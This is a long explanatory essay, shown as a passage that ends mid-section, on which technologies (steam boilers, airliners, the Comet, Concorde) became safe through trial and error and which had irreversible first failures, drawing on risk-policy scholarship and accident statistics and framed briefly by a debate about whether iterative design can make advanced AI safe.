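# Which Technologies Were Made Safe by Iteration and Which Had Irreversible First Failures

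## What it means for a technology to be made safe by iteration

Many technologies were dangerous when new and became safe through iteration, in which people build or use something, see it fail, find the cause, and change the design or the way they use it. Steam boilers burst and early airliners came apart in the air, and engineers studied the wreckage and built better ones. Iteration does not work everywhere. Some technologies did harm for decades before the evidence came in, and some undertakings, such as landing a space probe, allow one attempt and no repair.

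The contrast is now part of the debate about artificial intelligence. John Wentworth, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that humanity probably survives advanced AI if people can see its faults and keep correcting them, so most of the danger lies in cases where they cannot. Judging this claim requires some idea of what iteration depends on, which scholars of technological risk were already debating in the 1970s with nuclear power and pesticides in mind.

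### The cycle, and who bears the failures

In *Averting Catastrophe*, the political scientists Morone and Woodhouse (1988) divide trial and error into five steps: set a policy, observe its effects, try to correct the unwanted ones, observe the new outcome, and correct again. Their history of American pesticides includes an early example. Soon after inorganic pesticides came into use in the 1870s, beekeepers noticed damage to their bees. Orchardists had reason to listen, since their crops depended on pollination. Entomologists then enclosed a tree and its bees in netting, sprayed it as usual, and found that a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s agricultural advisers were telling farmers to wait until the blossom was over before spraying, and orchardists quickly did so, while still using the same chemical.

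Finding the cause is the step people most easily get wrong. In 1925 an illness spread through southern New Jersey and Philadelphia, and newspapers wrongly blamed spray residues on fruit. The federal inspectors who went looking found a real problem, partly by luck: some apples did have very high residues. The government then made its first seizure of contaminated produce under the 1906 food law.

A failure is irreversible if no later correction can undo its main effect. The term means little unless we also say for whom the failure is irreversible, and there are four levels to distinguish.

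- For the victim, every death is irreversible. After the loss of two de Havilland Comet airliners in the early 1950s, manufacturers gave up rectangular windows, which did nothing for the people on board.
- A project can end while everyone lives. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, gave people within fifty miles an average radiation dose below 1% of their yearly background exposure, and it was a financial disaster for the owner.
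- An industry can end too. Concorde, the supersonic airliner, had its one fatal crash in 2000 and retired in 2003, and Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, a sociological study of how regulators come to trust aircraft, observes that no manufacturer had seriously attempted anything similar since. The crash need not have been the only reason.
- For humanity there is no recorded example, and there could hardly be one. The outcome that Wentworth fears from advanced AI would belong here.

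Making a technology safe by iteration has usually involved losses that were permanent for someone. Iteration keeps working as long as those losses leave others able to learn from the failure and try again. For example, the airline industry learns from crashes that kill passengers, and when one utility loses its reactor, other utilities retrain their operators.

### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

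Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, gave one of the more permissive answers to the question of how many such losses a society should accept. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* within days of the Three Mile Island accident, Wildavsky (1979) attacked the rule that nobody may try anything without a guarantee against harm. He argued that anyone who must know in advance how a thing will turn out can do nothing new, and that the steam engine would never have passed such a test. On this view, safety comes from learning over time. First models are rarely reliable, and if people make fewer trials, they have fewer mistakes to learn from and more existing faults remain.

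The letter relies on a distinction between two strategies, anticipation and resilience, which Wildavsky and Wildavsky explain in *Risk and Safety*. Anticipation means preventing harm. It works only if people know what the harm will be, how probable it is, and what remedy would stop it without making things worse. Resilience means recovering from harm and learning from it. It requires much less foresight but a large stock of general resources, such as wealth, knowledge, communications and capable organisations, which people can use to deal with problems they never expected. Nine years after the letter, Wildavsky made the general case in *Searching for Safety* that taking risks makes life safer and that resilience is usually the better strategy.

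The word "usually" matters because the same book accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Even before the letter, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had allowed in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that where people believe the slightest error could spread into catastrophe, they would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. So Wildavsky never held that trial and error suits everything. The letter gives no test for identifying the exceptions, and it concedes that the principles for balancing anticipation against resilience are not evident.

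The letter also rejects the compromise of being cautious about the worst cases. A risk assessment already weighs each outcome by its probability and severity, so adding extra caution counts the severity twice. This is a good argument where the probabilities are known. For a new technology they mostly are not, and that is where Morone and Woodhouse disagree with the letter.

### Where trial and error breaks down

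Morone and Woodhouse wanted to explain why the United States had suffered no catastrophe from its hazardous civilian technologies. They studied toxic chemicals, nuclear power, recombinant DNA (splicing genes from one organism into another), ozone damage, and the greenhouse effect. They began with four features that should make trial and error fail.

The trials can be very large, sometimes global, so that a single error reaches billions of people. The effects can be irreversible, as when a species dies out or pollution reaches an aquifer that takes centuries to renew. The lag between the start of a harm and the evidence for it can be long. Persuasive evidence against the insecticide DDT took some twenty-five years to accumulate, and evidence against lead and asbestos took longer. There can also be too many hazards to watch. American industry was using more than sixty thousand chemicals, and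 toxicologists had adequately tested about two thousand of them for whether they cause cancer.

In the five histories Morone and Woodhouse found regulators using, often half-consciously, five strategies against these difficulties:

1. Protect against the worst outcome, by containing an accident, limiting the use of the technology, or banning parts of it.
2. Err on the side of caution while nobody knows how likely or how bad the harm is, for instance by making the developer prove safety.
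3. Test for the harm deliberately, ahead of experience.
4. Set priorities, so that the gravest hazards get attention first.
5. Learn from experience, with arrangements in place beforehand to catch errors and act on them.

The first four serve the fifth. When a problem is unfit for trial and error, Morone and Woodhouse would change the problem until trial and error fits it. They think the usual response, replacing trial and error with analysis, is a mistake because analysis needs the knowledge that is missing. If errors would be severe, they would build protection and then proceed by trial. If the lag is too long, they would try several options at once, as the wartime atomic bomb project did with rival methods of enriching uranium. If cause and effect are tangled, they would run pilot programmes that control the other influences.

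Morone and Woodhouse expected long delays before harm appeared to rule out trial and error for pesticides, but found that the delays had slowed learning without preventing it. Consumers in the 1980s appeared safer from pesticides than a generation earlier. But the record is short and covers only one country, and Morone and Woodhouse attribute it partly to luck and partly to consequences that had not yet arrived. In 1984, a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed at least two thousand people.

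In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the "dilemma of control". While a technology is young, governments could change it easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, change has become expensive and slow. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, attributes this later difficulty to entrenchment, as other technologies, investments and expectations build up around the first technology. Collingridge advised preferring technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and inexpensive to fix, which tends to mean small units, short lead times and little sunk capital. In later experience, the dilemma has been less severe. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that looks back over forty years of regulation, points out that a new technology often does its harm through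 old mechanisms. A novel engine still emits familiar pollutants, which regulators can foresee without understanding the engine. Even so, controls typically arrived late, after millions of dirty cars were on the road, and the article counts this as success only if the environment can tolerate the delay.

### Six conditions

Taken together, these writers supply six conditions for iteration to make a technology safe. Each is a matter of degree.

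- Failures are survivable. Morone and Woodhouse require that the effects of error be "bearably mild". They must at least leave someone able to make the next attempt.
- Failures are visible. Morone and Woodhouse ask for feedback that is intelligible and fairly prompt. Wentworth locates the commonest breakdown at this step, and adds in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that people can blind themselves by rewarding the absence of reported problems.
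- Failures are numerous enough. This comes from Downer, for whom the faults that escape engineers' tests tend to appear only in rare circumstances, and so only after a great many hours of use. The accumulated record of ordinary use is service experience, as opposed to laboratory tests and calculations. It includes near misses, events that could have become serious accidents but did not.
- Failures are informative about the next version. Downer again: lessons from an accident are often so specific that a new design makes them useless. Design stability is Downer's term for keeping new versions so close to old ones that past experience still applies.
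- Failures are correctable in units already in use. Morone and Woodhouse describe the ideal for a reactor flaw: the regulator works out a remedy, finds every other reactor with the same flaw, and orders the repair. Such a withdrawal or repair of existing units is a recall. Without it, a better design protects only the people who get the new one.
- Someone has the motive and the authority to act. Morone and Woodhouse found many in the American nuclear industry who believed that proposing a safety improvement would only hurt them, since opponents would cite it as proof that existing reactors were unsafe and regulators would then order expensive refits.

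### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how much iteration depends on surviving failures. Suppose each try fails with probability 0.1, and people learn enough from each failure to halve that probability. One failure brings it to 0.05, two to 0.025, and three to 0.0125, or one in eighty. The first failure comes after ten tries on average, the second after another twenty and the third after another forty, so three failures take about seventy tries. Each further halving takes twice as many tries as the last. Getting below one in a million this way takes seventeen failures and roughly 1.3 million tries, which is feasible for airline flights but not for machines that people build by the dozen.

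Now suppose that the first failure ends everything, and that nobody learns anything between tries. The chance of surviving twenty tries is 0.9^20, or about 12%. It falls below one half after seven. For a 90% chance of surviving all twenty, the builders would need a failure probability of about 0.005 on every try, including the first. In the case where failures are survivable, engineers reach that level only after their fifth failure.

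This result depends heavily on the assumption that nobody learns anything between tries. People can learn from tests and near misses without a disaster. If such lessons halved the risk after every five tries, the chance of surviving twenty would rise from 12% to about 38%. Timing matters even more than the number of lessons, because most of the danger falls on the earliest attempts. Halving the risk once before the first try, with nothing learned afterwards, gives a survival chance of 0.95^20, or about 36%, nearly as high as with three halvings spread over the series.

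## Steam boilers: frequent local explosions and a century of correction

Steam boilers are the clearest case of a dangerous technology that became safe through many failures. An explosion could wreck a mill and kill everyone near it, but tens of thousands of other boilers kept working, and their owners could make them safer. Recorded explosions of stationary boilers in Britain killed 1,565 people between 1800 and 1869, according to parliamentary committee figures cited in Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*. The early counts are almost certainly too low.

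### Why boilers burst

Eighteenth-century boilers rarely worked above 10 pounds per square inch and seldom exploded. James Watt knew that higher pressure would give more power for less fuel, but he opposed it as too dangerous. After his patent expired in 1800, Richard Trevithick in England and Oliver Evans in the United States soon built high-pressure engines. Watt's campaign against them, helped by some well-publicised accidents, slowed their spread in England and pushed makers to fit safety devices. Even so, Britain had thousands of high-pressure boilers by the 1840s. The computer scientist Nancy Leveson tells this story in a 2021 essay in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*.

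The tension in the wall of a cylindrical boiler rises with the pressure and the diameter, and falls as the wall gets thicker. So a boiler comes closer to bursting if the pressure goes up, if the metal thins or weakens, or if the strain collects at one seam. Marten, in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, sorted 1,046 explosions by cause, including those on ships and locomotives. He could assign a cause to 649 of them:

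- 145 came from worn or corroded metal.
- 137 came from excess pressure, often because someone had wedged or overweighted the safety valve. Some British boiler-minders put bricks on it.
- 125 came from faulty construction or neglected repairs. In the large "haystack" boilers, the angle iron joining the sides to the bottom bent with every change of pressure until it gave way.
- 119 came from the collapse of internal tubes that were too weak.
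- 114 came mostly from low water or from scale on the plates. Either left metal in the fire with no water against it, and hot iron is weak.
- 9 came from outside causes such as lightning.

Marten was chief engineer of a boiler inspection and insurance company, so he had a commercial interest in attributing explosions to causes that inspectors could find. But a remedy for any single cause on his list would have prevented only a minority of the explosions.

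Early engineers misread the causes partly because the explosions were so violent. When a boiler's wall tears, the pressure drops and the water inside, which is far above its normal boiling point, turns to steam all at once, so a rusted boiler can demolish a building even at its ordinary working pressure. Many observers thought that steam alone could not do this. Some supposed that the steam had split into hydrogen and oxygen and detonated, which gave them little reason to look for rust. As late as 1866, a Leicester jury accepted this theory for a boiler whose shell, Marten thought, had been too weak around the manhole.

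### The Franklin Institute and the Steamboat Acts

Accidents on American steamboats led to the first experiments on why boilers explode. In 1830 the boiler of the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis and killed some sixty people. The Treasury then paid for apparatus at the Franklin Institute, a society for applied science in Philadelphia, in what historians regard as the first federal research grant. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes the work. Between 1831 and 1836 a team under Alexander Dallas Bache tested the popular theories one by one, and blew up boilers in a quarry. It found that water did not decompose inside a boiler, that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure, and that injecting water into hot, dry steam lowered the pressure, although many people had believed that it caused explosions.

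The Institute printed only 500 copies of the report, and few people on the rivers knew of it. It began to circulate widely in 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents included long abstracts of it in a report with a print run of 10,000.

Congress was slow to legislate. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a history of the steamboat laws, lists the obstacles: opposition from owners, disagreement about what caused the explosions, and doubts about whether the Constitution allowed Congress to interfere with private property in this way. In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people, and Congress passed the first federal safety regulation that year. It required inspections every six months but set no criteria for them. Inspectors' only income from the work was the five dollars that owners paid them per visit. Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect of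 the law on explosions.

The 1852 Act was much stricter. Once a year, inspectors from a new federal service had to fill each boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times its working level, which exposes a weak boiler without an explosion. They also licensed engineers and could order changes at any time. The law required a safety valve in a locked case and an adequate water supply. The water rule mattered because the feed pumps on many boats had run off the main shaft and stopped when the boat docked, while the fires kept burning, and most explosions happened at or near docks. Some owners had already begun to fit independent pumps before the Act.

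The Evans safety guard, which came out of the Franklin Institute's scientific research, failed as a remedy. It used an alloy that melted at a set temperature to warn of overheating, and after 1852 the Treasury put it on hundreds of steamboats. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) reports that it apparently worked badly. Steamboat engineers called the guards "intolerable nuisances", and their resistance ended its use by the early 1860s.

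Explosions on the western rivers fell throughout this period, but how much of the decline came before 1852 depends on the denominator used to calculate the rate. The rates below are based on yearly figures from Langlois and colleagues.

| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Explosions a year per 100,000 tons of steamboats |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 38 | 19 |
| 1848–52 | 8 | 10 |
| 1853–60 | 2.3 | 3 |

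Langlois and colleagues measure safety per person-mile and stress that it was improving steadily before effective regulation. That is the right measure for a passenger deciding whether to travel, but boats were also carrying more people farther, which lowers the rate even if boilers are no safer. Explosions per ton of shipping only halved in the two decades or so before the 1852 Act, then fell by two thirds within a few years. The per-ton rate understates the earlier improvement because it ignores the extra running, so the true improvement before 1852 probably lies between the two. The first row is based on only 17 explosions.

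### Britain: inquests, inspectors and insurers

Until the 1880s, coroners' inquests were the only regular investigations of British factory boiler explosions, and they were held only when someone had died. Jurors knew little about boilers and almost always returned a verdict of accidental death. William Fairbairn, a leading engineer, complained that owners took this verdict "as a licence for a repetition of neglect". One boilermaker told a parliamentary committee that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion". Injured workers could rarely win damages.

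In 1855 Fairbairn and a group of Manchester manufacturers founded an association to inspect its members' boilers, partly to remove any excuse for government inspection. It still covered fewer than 2,000 boilers in the 1860s. According to Fressoz's *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, its chief engineer left in 1859 to start a company that combined inspection with insurance, which Fairbairn had rejected because he thought it would make owners careless. By 1865 the new company covered more than 10,000 boilers. It charged 17 shillings a year per boiler for inspection and 3 for insurance. Its inspectors tracked corrosion from visit to visit and proposed repairs.

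Insurers could refuse to renew a policy, but they had no power to shut a boiler down. Some owners kept using boilers that their insurer had rejected, at times with disastrous results. In 1870 private inspectors checked fewer than 20,000 boilers, less than a fifth of the total. In 1871 a parliamentary committee, whose chairman helped run the Manchester association, decided against making inspection compulsory.

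The modest Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 required owners to report explosions to the Board of Trade, which could hold an inquiry whether or not anyone had died. From 1884 the Board published the results every year, which gave Britain a proper record of failures. Trade unions hoped that findings of neglect would help workers under an 1880 law on employers' liability. The Act required no inspections and no qualifications for boiler-minders, and Bartrip points out that deaths had already passed their peak. Britain had no rules for industrial boilers themselves until 1902.

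### The American boiler code

The United States regulated boilers on land even less. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866 on the British model. By the start of 1888, it had inspected 799,582 boilers and found 93,022 dangerous defects, according to *Steam*, a boiler maker's handbook of the period. But most owners did not buy its policies. Meanwhile, the typical pressure rose from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers.

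In March 1905 an old backup boiler at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, exploded and shot up through the roof. The building collapsed and burned, and 58 people died. *Learning from Ignorance* (Thomson, 2013) notes that an inspector had examined the boiler three months earlier and that investigators blamed a "hidden defect". After another shoe factory explosion, in nearby Lynn in 1906, Massachusetts adopted the strictest boiler rules in the country.

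ASME turned the idea into a national code in 1914. Until then, manufacturers had designed boilers as they saw fit. The code set the maximum working pressure for a given boiler, the minimum distance between rows of rivets, and the minimum capacity of relief valves. Some manufacturers fought it, and one Philadelphia engineer accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company. Most American states and Canadian provinces later wrote it into law. By about 1970, boiler explosions in the United States had fallen almost to zero, even though power stations were running at about 160 atmospheres, compared with ten or less in the nineteenth century. Thomson credits better steel, welding and crack detection as well as better rules.

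### The fall as a rate

Boiler explosions were already killing many Americans before the code. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (1881) gives the Hartford company's count of 170 explosions and 259 deaths in 1880. The table compares such counts with the number of boilers in use, where estimates exist. Britain held no census of boilers, so the British rates are approximate.

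| Country and period | Explosions a year | Deaths a year | Boilers in use | Deaths a year per 10,000 boilers | Source of counts or rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1840s | 10 | 21 | unknown | unknown | Bartrip |
| Britain, 1850s | 25 | 49 | unknown | unknown | Bartrip |
| Britain, 1860s | 48 | 71 | 80,000–90,000 | 8–9 | Bartrip |
| Britain, 1878–85 | 41 | 41 | 100,000–120,000 | 3–4 | Bartrip |
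| Britain, 1882–92 | about 55 | about 30 | about 115,000 | 2.4 | Fressoz |
| Britain, 1905 | unknown | 14 | unknown | unknown | IEEE PSES |
| United States, 1882–92 | about 200 | about 290 | about 100,000 | 29 | Fressoz |
| United States, 1905 | unknown | 383 | unknown | unknown | IEEE PSES |

In the 1880s an American boiler was about four times as likely to explode as a British one and caused about twelve times as many deaths. Many of the American boilers were cheap machines in remote sawmills, which explains part of the gap.

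### Who made boilers safe

An explosion destroyed the owner's property, but for decades this was not enough motive for industry to learn by itself. Although British deaths eventually fell while the state was doing very little, they had grown faster than steam power from about 1840 to 1869, and most owners declined inspection even when it cost a pound a year.

Inspection by insurers is better supported by evidence. In the 1860s, about 6 in 10,000 British boilers exploded each year, compared with about 2 in 10,000 insured boilers. If a fifth of boilers were insured, the rate for the rest must have been about 7. If the insured share then rose to one half, as in the 1880s, and both rates stayed the same, the average would fall to 4.5. Recorded rates for that period ranged from about 3.4 to 4.9, so the spread of inspection could account for most of the fall in explosions. This is an upper estimate,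 because careful owners were the most likely to insure. Mild steel, machine riveting and better-braced boiler ends also arrived in the same decades, and better medical care may have saved some of the injured.

The French government imposed safety standards on boilers from 1823, before the country had suffered any such accident. In 1828 it set their minimum thickness by an equation, t = 0.018d(n − 1) + 3, where d is the diameter and n the working pressure in atmospheres. Yet in the 1860s French boilers exploded about as often as British ones. The equation only covered how a boiler was built, and many boilers failed because of what happened to them in use. Fressoz attributes the French record to weak monitoring. A French official looked at the outside of each boiler once a year, while British insurers visited five times a year and went inside on one visit.

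Laws worked much better when they required competent people to test boilers in use, as the 1852 Act did. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for steamboat safety than regulation. Their statistics give more support to regulation, since they show a sharp drop after 1852 and include no measure of research. The research probably helped most by giving inspectors a better idea of what to look for. Accidents prompted nearly every reform, but people learned little about their causes until engineers began to collect the details.

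Correction was slow. In Britain, about seventy years passed between the first high-pressure engines and a lasting fall in deaths. The Commissioner of Patents estimated that steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people in the United States from 1816 to 1848. American boilers on land had no national code until 1914.

### Boilers on the six conditions

Boilers fully meet two of the six conditions for iteration. First, society could survive their failures. People kept building boilers even after those on the *Sultana*, a Mississippi steamboat, exploded in 1865 and killed more than 1,500 people. Second, failures were numerous. American boilers exploded more than 2,000 times in the 1880s alone, and every dangerous defect that an inspector caught was a near miss in which no one died.

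Steam boilers largely meet a third condition, that lessons from a failure apply to the next version. Corrosion, low water and weak seams threatened every design, so a lesson from one boiler usually applied to others, although rising pressures kept eroding the safety margin that engineers had gained.

Visibility was mixed because explosions were obvious but their causes were easy to mistake, and Britain kept no official record of non-fatal explosions before 1882. Correction in use was also mixed. Owners could patch a boiler, lower its pressure or scrap it, and inspectors could find the boilers that needed such action, but for most of the century nobody could order the recall of a dangerous boiler on land.

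Motive and authority were the weakest parts of the effort to make boilers safer. Insurers had a motive to prevent explosions but no authority to impose rules, and for decades governments chose not to use the authority they had.

### Leveson's comparison with software

Leveson wrote the essay in the IEEE PSES newsletter in the early 1990s to warn engineers who were using computers to control dangerous machinery. Leveson thought that software engineering lagged behind hardware, as boiler design had lagged behind engine design. Boiler makers had added safety valves and fusible plugs before they understood what went on inside a boiler, and had assumed that operators would be careful, when many were untrained and under pressure to get more work done. Leveson thought that software engineers were likewise adopting techniques that nobody had properly tested.

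The essay's main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose designers removed the usual hardware interlocks and relied on software checks. The company fitted hardware protection only after the machine had given several patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Leveson advised keeping safety-critical software simple and backing it up with independent hardware. She considered a Canadian nuclear shutdown system with about 6,000 lines of code a good model, unlike a British one with 100,000 lines.

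Leveson also noted where the comparison fails. A boiler explosion could kill only people nearby, but computers were beginning to control systems capable of such large-scale destruction that even a few accidents might be disastrous.

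## Airliners: why accidents taught designers so much

An air crash, like a boiler explosion, kills people on board or nearby, but everyone else can still investigate the cause. Airlines and manufacturers have used that chance far better than boiler owners did. Downer thinks the usual explanation, careful testing and strict rules, cannot fully explain this, because regulators require a level of reliability that no test could confirm.

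### The Wright brothers

In the early days the inventor was usually also the pilot, so one bad failure could end the project. Otto Lilienthal, a German pioneer, had made many successful glides before he lost control, fell and broke his neck. The Roots of Progress' *Developing a technology with safety in mind* describes how Wilbur and Orville Wright tried to avoid the same fate. They decided that control was the main problem and spent years on gliders before adding an engine. Wilbur reasoned that if the pilot could control the machine, an engine failure would mean only a slow descent. The brothers sometimes flew a glider like a kite from the ground, and when they went up themselves, they stayed low over soft sand. They found the published aerodynamic tables unreliable, so they built a wind tunnel and made their own. Samuel Langley, who had more money and a head start, put power before control,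 and his last machine crashed into the Potomac.

The essay calls this trial and error, since the Wrights could not have learned how to control an aeroplane from any theory of the time. The opposing view is that they learned most of what they needed from kites, birds, tests of separate parts and the wind tunnel, and so needed few dangerous trials of the aeroplane itself. The disagreement is largely about what counts as a trial. The brothers iterated mostly on things that could fail without killing anyone, but this was no longer possible once they gave demonstrations with passengers. In 1908 Orville crashed, and his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge, died.

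### A standard that no test can show

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, must approve each new airliner design before it carries passengers. It requires any system whose failure could bring the aircraft down to average more than a billion flight hours between failures.

If such a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). Testers who see no failure in n hours can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn ≈ 3, so the highest rate consistent with the test is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To bring that limit down to one failure per billion hours, the testers need three billion hours without a failure. A single unit running day and night would take about 342,000 years, and a thousand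 units would take 342 years. If one failure occurred during the test, they would need about 4.7 billion hours.

Downer gives a shorter time, 114,000 years, or one billion hours. A failure-free run of that length would be weaker evidence, because it would rule out only failure rates above three per billion hours.

Officially, engineers get around the problem with redundancy. If two independent units do the same job and either one is enough, the chance that both fail in the same hour is the product of their separate chances. Each unit then needs to fail no more than once in about 32,000 hours, which engineers could show by testing a hundred units for six weeks.

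But the units are never fully independent. If one failure in a thousand also disables the second unit, the pair will fail about thirty times as often as the standard allows. Birds fly in flocks, for example, so a strike on one engine makes a strike on the other more likely. An engine can also explode and damage the rest of the aircraft.

Engineers cannot be sure that their tests resemble real service. The FAA requires them to fire freshly killed birds from a cannon into a running engine, but specialists still argue about the type of bird, the number and the speed. Such uncertainty would hardly matter for an ordinary machine, but it can easily be much larger than a claimed failure probability of one in a billion.

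Yet the predictions have mostly turned out to be right. Airliners have flown enough for people to compare the calculations with the record, and they rarely crash because a system failed. But the record is still too short to prove that a single system meets the standard. That would take three billion flight hours, and Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) puts the total for all Western-built jets since 1959 at 1.969 billion.

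The world's jets now fly 78 million hours a year, which is enough to test many critical systems together. If an aircraft had a hundred such systems, each failing at exactly the maximum allowed rate of once per billion hours, one of them should fail about every ten million hours. Thirty million hours without a failure would then be enough to test the whole set.

### Downer's answer

Downer argues that regulators judge a new aircraft's reliability from how earlier aircraft have performed, not really from tests. They satisfy themselves that the design changes will do no harm, then assume that the new aircraft will be about as reliable as its predecessors. Armies judge rifles in much the same way, from how often they have failed in the past.

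Finding rare faults requires an enormous amount of service experience. A fault might appear only when a particular arrangement of rivets, a small manufacturing flaw and damp, salty air occur together. Airlines find such combinations because they fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft, often for more than twenty hours a day.

The experience is useful only if the next aircraft resembles the last, which is why Downer emphasises design stability. Manufacturers have been refining the same basic airframe for almost seventy years. Two of their largest recent changes were composite materials and fly-by-wire controls, which send the pilot's commands electronically. Both could reduce weight and therefore fuel use, but manufacturers adopted them only after air forces had used them for decades. Air forces accept more risk in return for an advantage in combat, so military use has served as an unofficial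 test programme for airliners.

Making aircraft safer also requires investigating accidents. Under the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs civil aviation, the state where an accident happens is responsible for investigating it. Several countries have permanent investigation boards, including the National Transportation Safety Board in the United States, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch in Britain and the BEA in France. Investigators sometimes spend years searching the ocean floor for wreckage. Boeing records what it has learned from aircraft in service in a volume called *Design Objectives and Criteria*, which its engineers use when they start planning a new jetliner. Victorian boiler inquests relied on untrained juries and had no comparable system for investigating accidents or recording their lessons.

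A regulator could predict a new aircraft's reliability from service experience and design stability alone. Investigating accidents lets the industry improve that reliability. Downer concludes that manufacturers learned to make one particular kind of aircraft extremely reliable, and that this gives little reason to trust similar predictions for nuclear reactors, which are few and varied.

### The Comet

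The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. Its cabin was pressurised for flying at high altitude, so the fuselage stretched slightly on every climb and relaxed on every descent. Repeated stretching can crack metal even when each load is far too small to break it, a process called fatigue. The strain is greatest around the corners of openings such as windows.

Three Comets broke up in flight, in May 1953, January 1954 and April 1954. Investigators attributed the first loss to a thunderstorm. After the second, the airline grounded its Comets, modified the parts engineers suspected, and resumed flights in March without knowing the cause. The third Comet broke up about two weeks later.

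Government engineers then put a complete Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure. The cabin burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, from a crack at the corner of an opening. The two aircraft that broke up in 1954 had made only about 1,300 and 900 flights.

De Havilland had tested for fatigue, and its test section had lasted about 18,000 cycles. But engineers had earlier pumped the same section up to about twice the normal pressure to check its strength. This had stretched the metal around the corners and made it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in the aircraft airlines were flying. In Downer's words, the tests "imperfectly represented some significant variables". Repeating the tests on the same section would only have made the company more confident.

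The lesson remained useful after the Comet because every later jet airliner also had a pressurised cabin. De Havilland gained much less from it. Its redesigned Comet began transatlantic service in October 1958, and Boeing's larger 707 followed within weeks.

### How far the risk has fallen

Arnold Barnett, a professor of management science at MIT, measures the risk of flying as a passenger's chance of dying on a given flight. His figures cover accidents and deliberate attacks worldwide, and the latest are in the MIT News article *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*.

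| Period | Passenger boardings per death | Improvement on the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 | – |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

The risk has fallen by a factor of 39, but only partly because of better aircraft design. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2004) lists 136 hull losses (accidents that damaged an aircraft beyond economic repair) with known causes from 1994 to 2003. Investigators attributed 84 mainly to the crew and 19 to the aircraft. Barnett credits training and the work of regulators as well as new equipment such as collision-avoidance systems.

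Differences between countries suggest the same thing. In 2018–22, passengers in the worst-performing group of countries were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the best group. Airlines in both groups buy from much the same manufacturers, so much of the gap must come from how they operate and maintain their aircraft. Some of the improvement in operations still comes from iteration, since investigators' findings change crew training as well as aircraft design.

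In 2025 airlines had 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights, according to their trade association, IATA (2026). Eight were fatal, killing 394 people on board, up from 244 the year before. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) also counts 35 people killed on the ground or in other aircraft, and reports that the toll was the highest in seven years. Two accidents caused 77% of the deaths on board: the crash of Air India Flight 171 at Ahmedabad, and a collision between a regional jet and an army helicopter near Washington. Boeing's 2026 summary counts only 67 deaths on board. It excludes turboprops, and it omits the Air India crash because the cause is still undetermined.

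A year dominated by two accidents is weak evidence of a trend. The fatal accident rate fell from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–25.

Investigation is also patchier than Downer's account might suggest. For accidents between 2019 and 2023, IATA found that states had completed only 63% of the reports in line with the Chicago Convention. In Africa, which has the highest accident rate of any region, states had completed 19%. But the former Soviet states in IATA's data had the best completion rate, 81%, and the second-highest accident rate, so finishing reports is not enough to keep accident rates low.

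### Concorde

Design stability is hard to define. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* credits falling accident rates partly to the new technologies in each generation of aircraft. Airbus benefits from this view because it sells new aircraft, and Downer could reply that the technologies came in slowly. But nobody has an agreed measure of how much change is too much. Without one, it is easy to decide whether a change was small or radical by looking at whether the aircraft later crashed. Concorde and the Boeing 737 MAX are difficult cases, but they help here because people could classify both before their accidents. Concorde was plainly new, and regulators treated the 737 MAX as mostly old.

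To fly at twice the speed of sound, Concorde needed a new wing shape, special alloys, an unusually high cruising altitude and a movable nose so that the pilots could see the runway. Only 14 entered service. Downer says they made about 50,000 flights in all, while 737s made about 232 million in the same period.

Both numbers look wrong. Boeing's 2004 summary lists one hull loss for Concorde and a rate of 11.36 per million departures, which implies about 88,000 flights. The same chart implies roughly 110 million flights for the 737, and all Western-built jets together had made only 430 million since 1959. Concorde's rate was about seven times the average of 1.65 per million for Western-built jets, which is much worse but not quite the order of magnitude that Downer gives.

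One crash is also too few to establish an accident rate. An aircraft of average safety would have had about one chance in seven of at least one hull loss in Concorde's 88,000 flights. Even if all of those flights had ended safely, the rule of three would have ruled out only rates above 34 per million flights, twenty times the average. Concorde's 24 years without a fatal accident were therefore very little evidence that it was as safe as other airliners.

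Concorde's near misses are more informative than its single crash. The archive search in BEA's *Concorde Accident Report* found 57 cases of burst or deflated tyres, roughly one for every 1,500 flights. Twelve damaged the wings or fuel tanks, and in six a tank was punctured.

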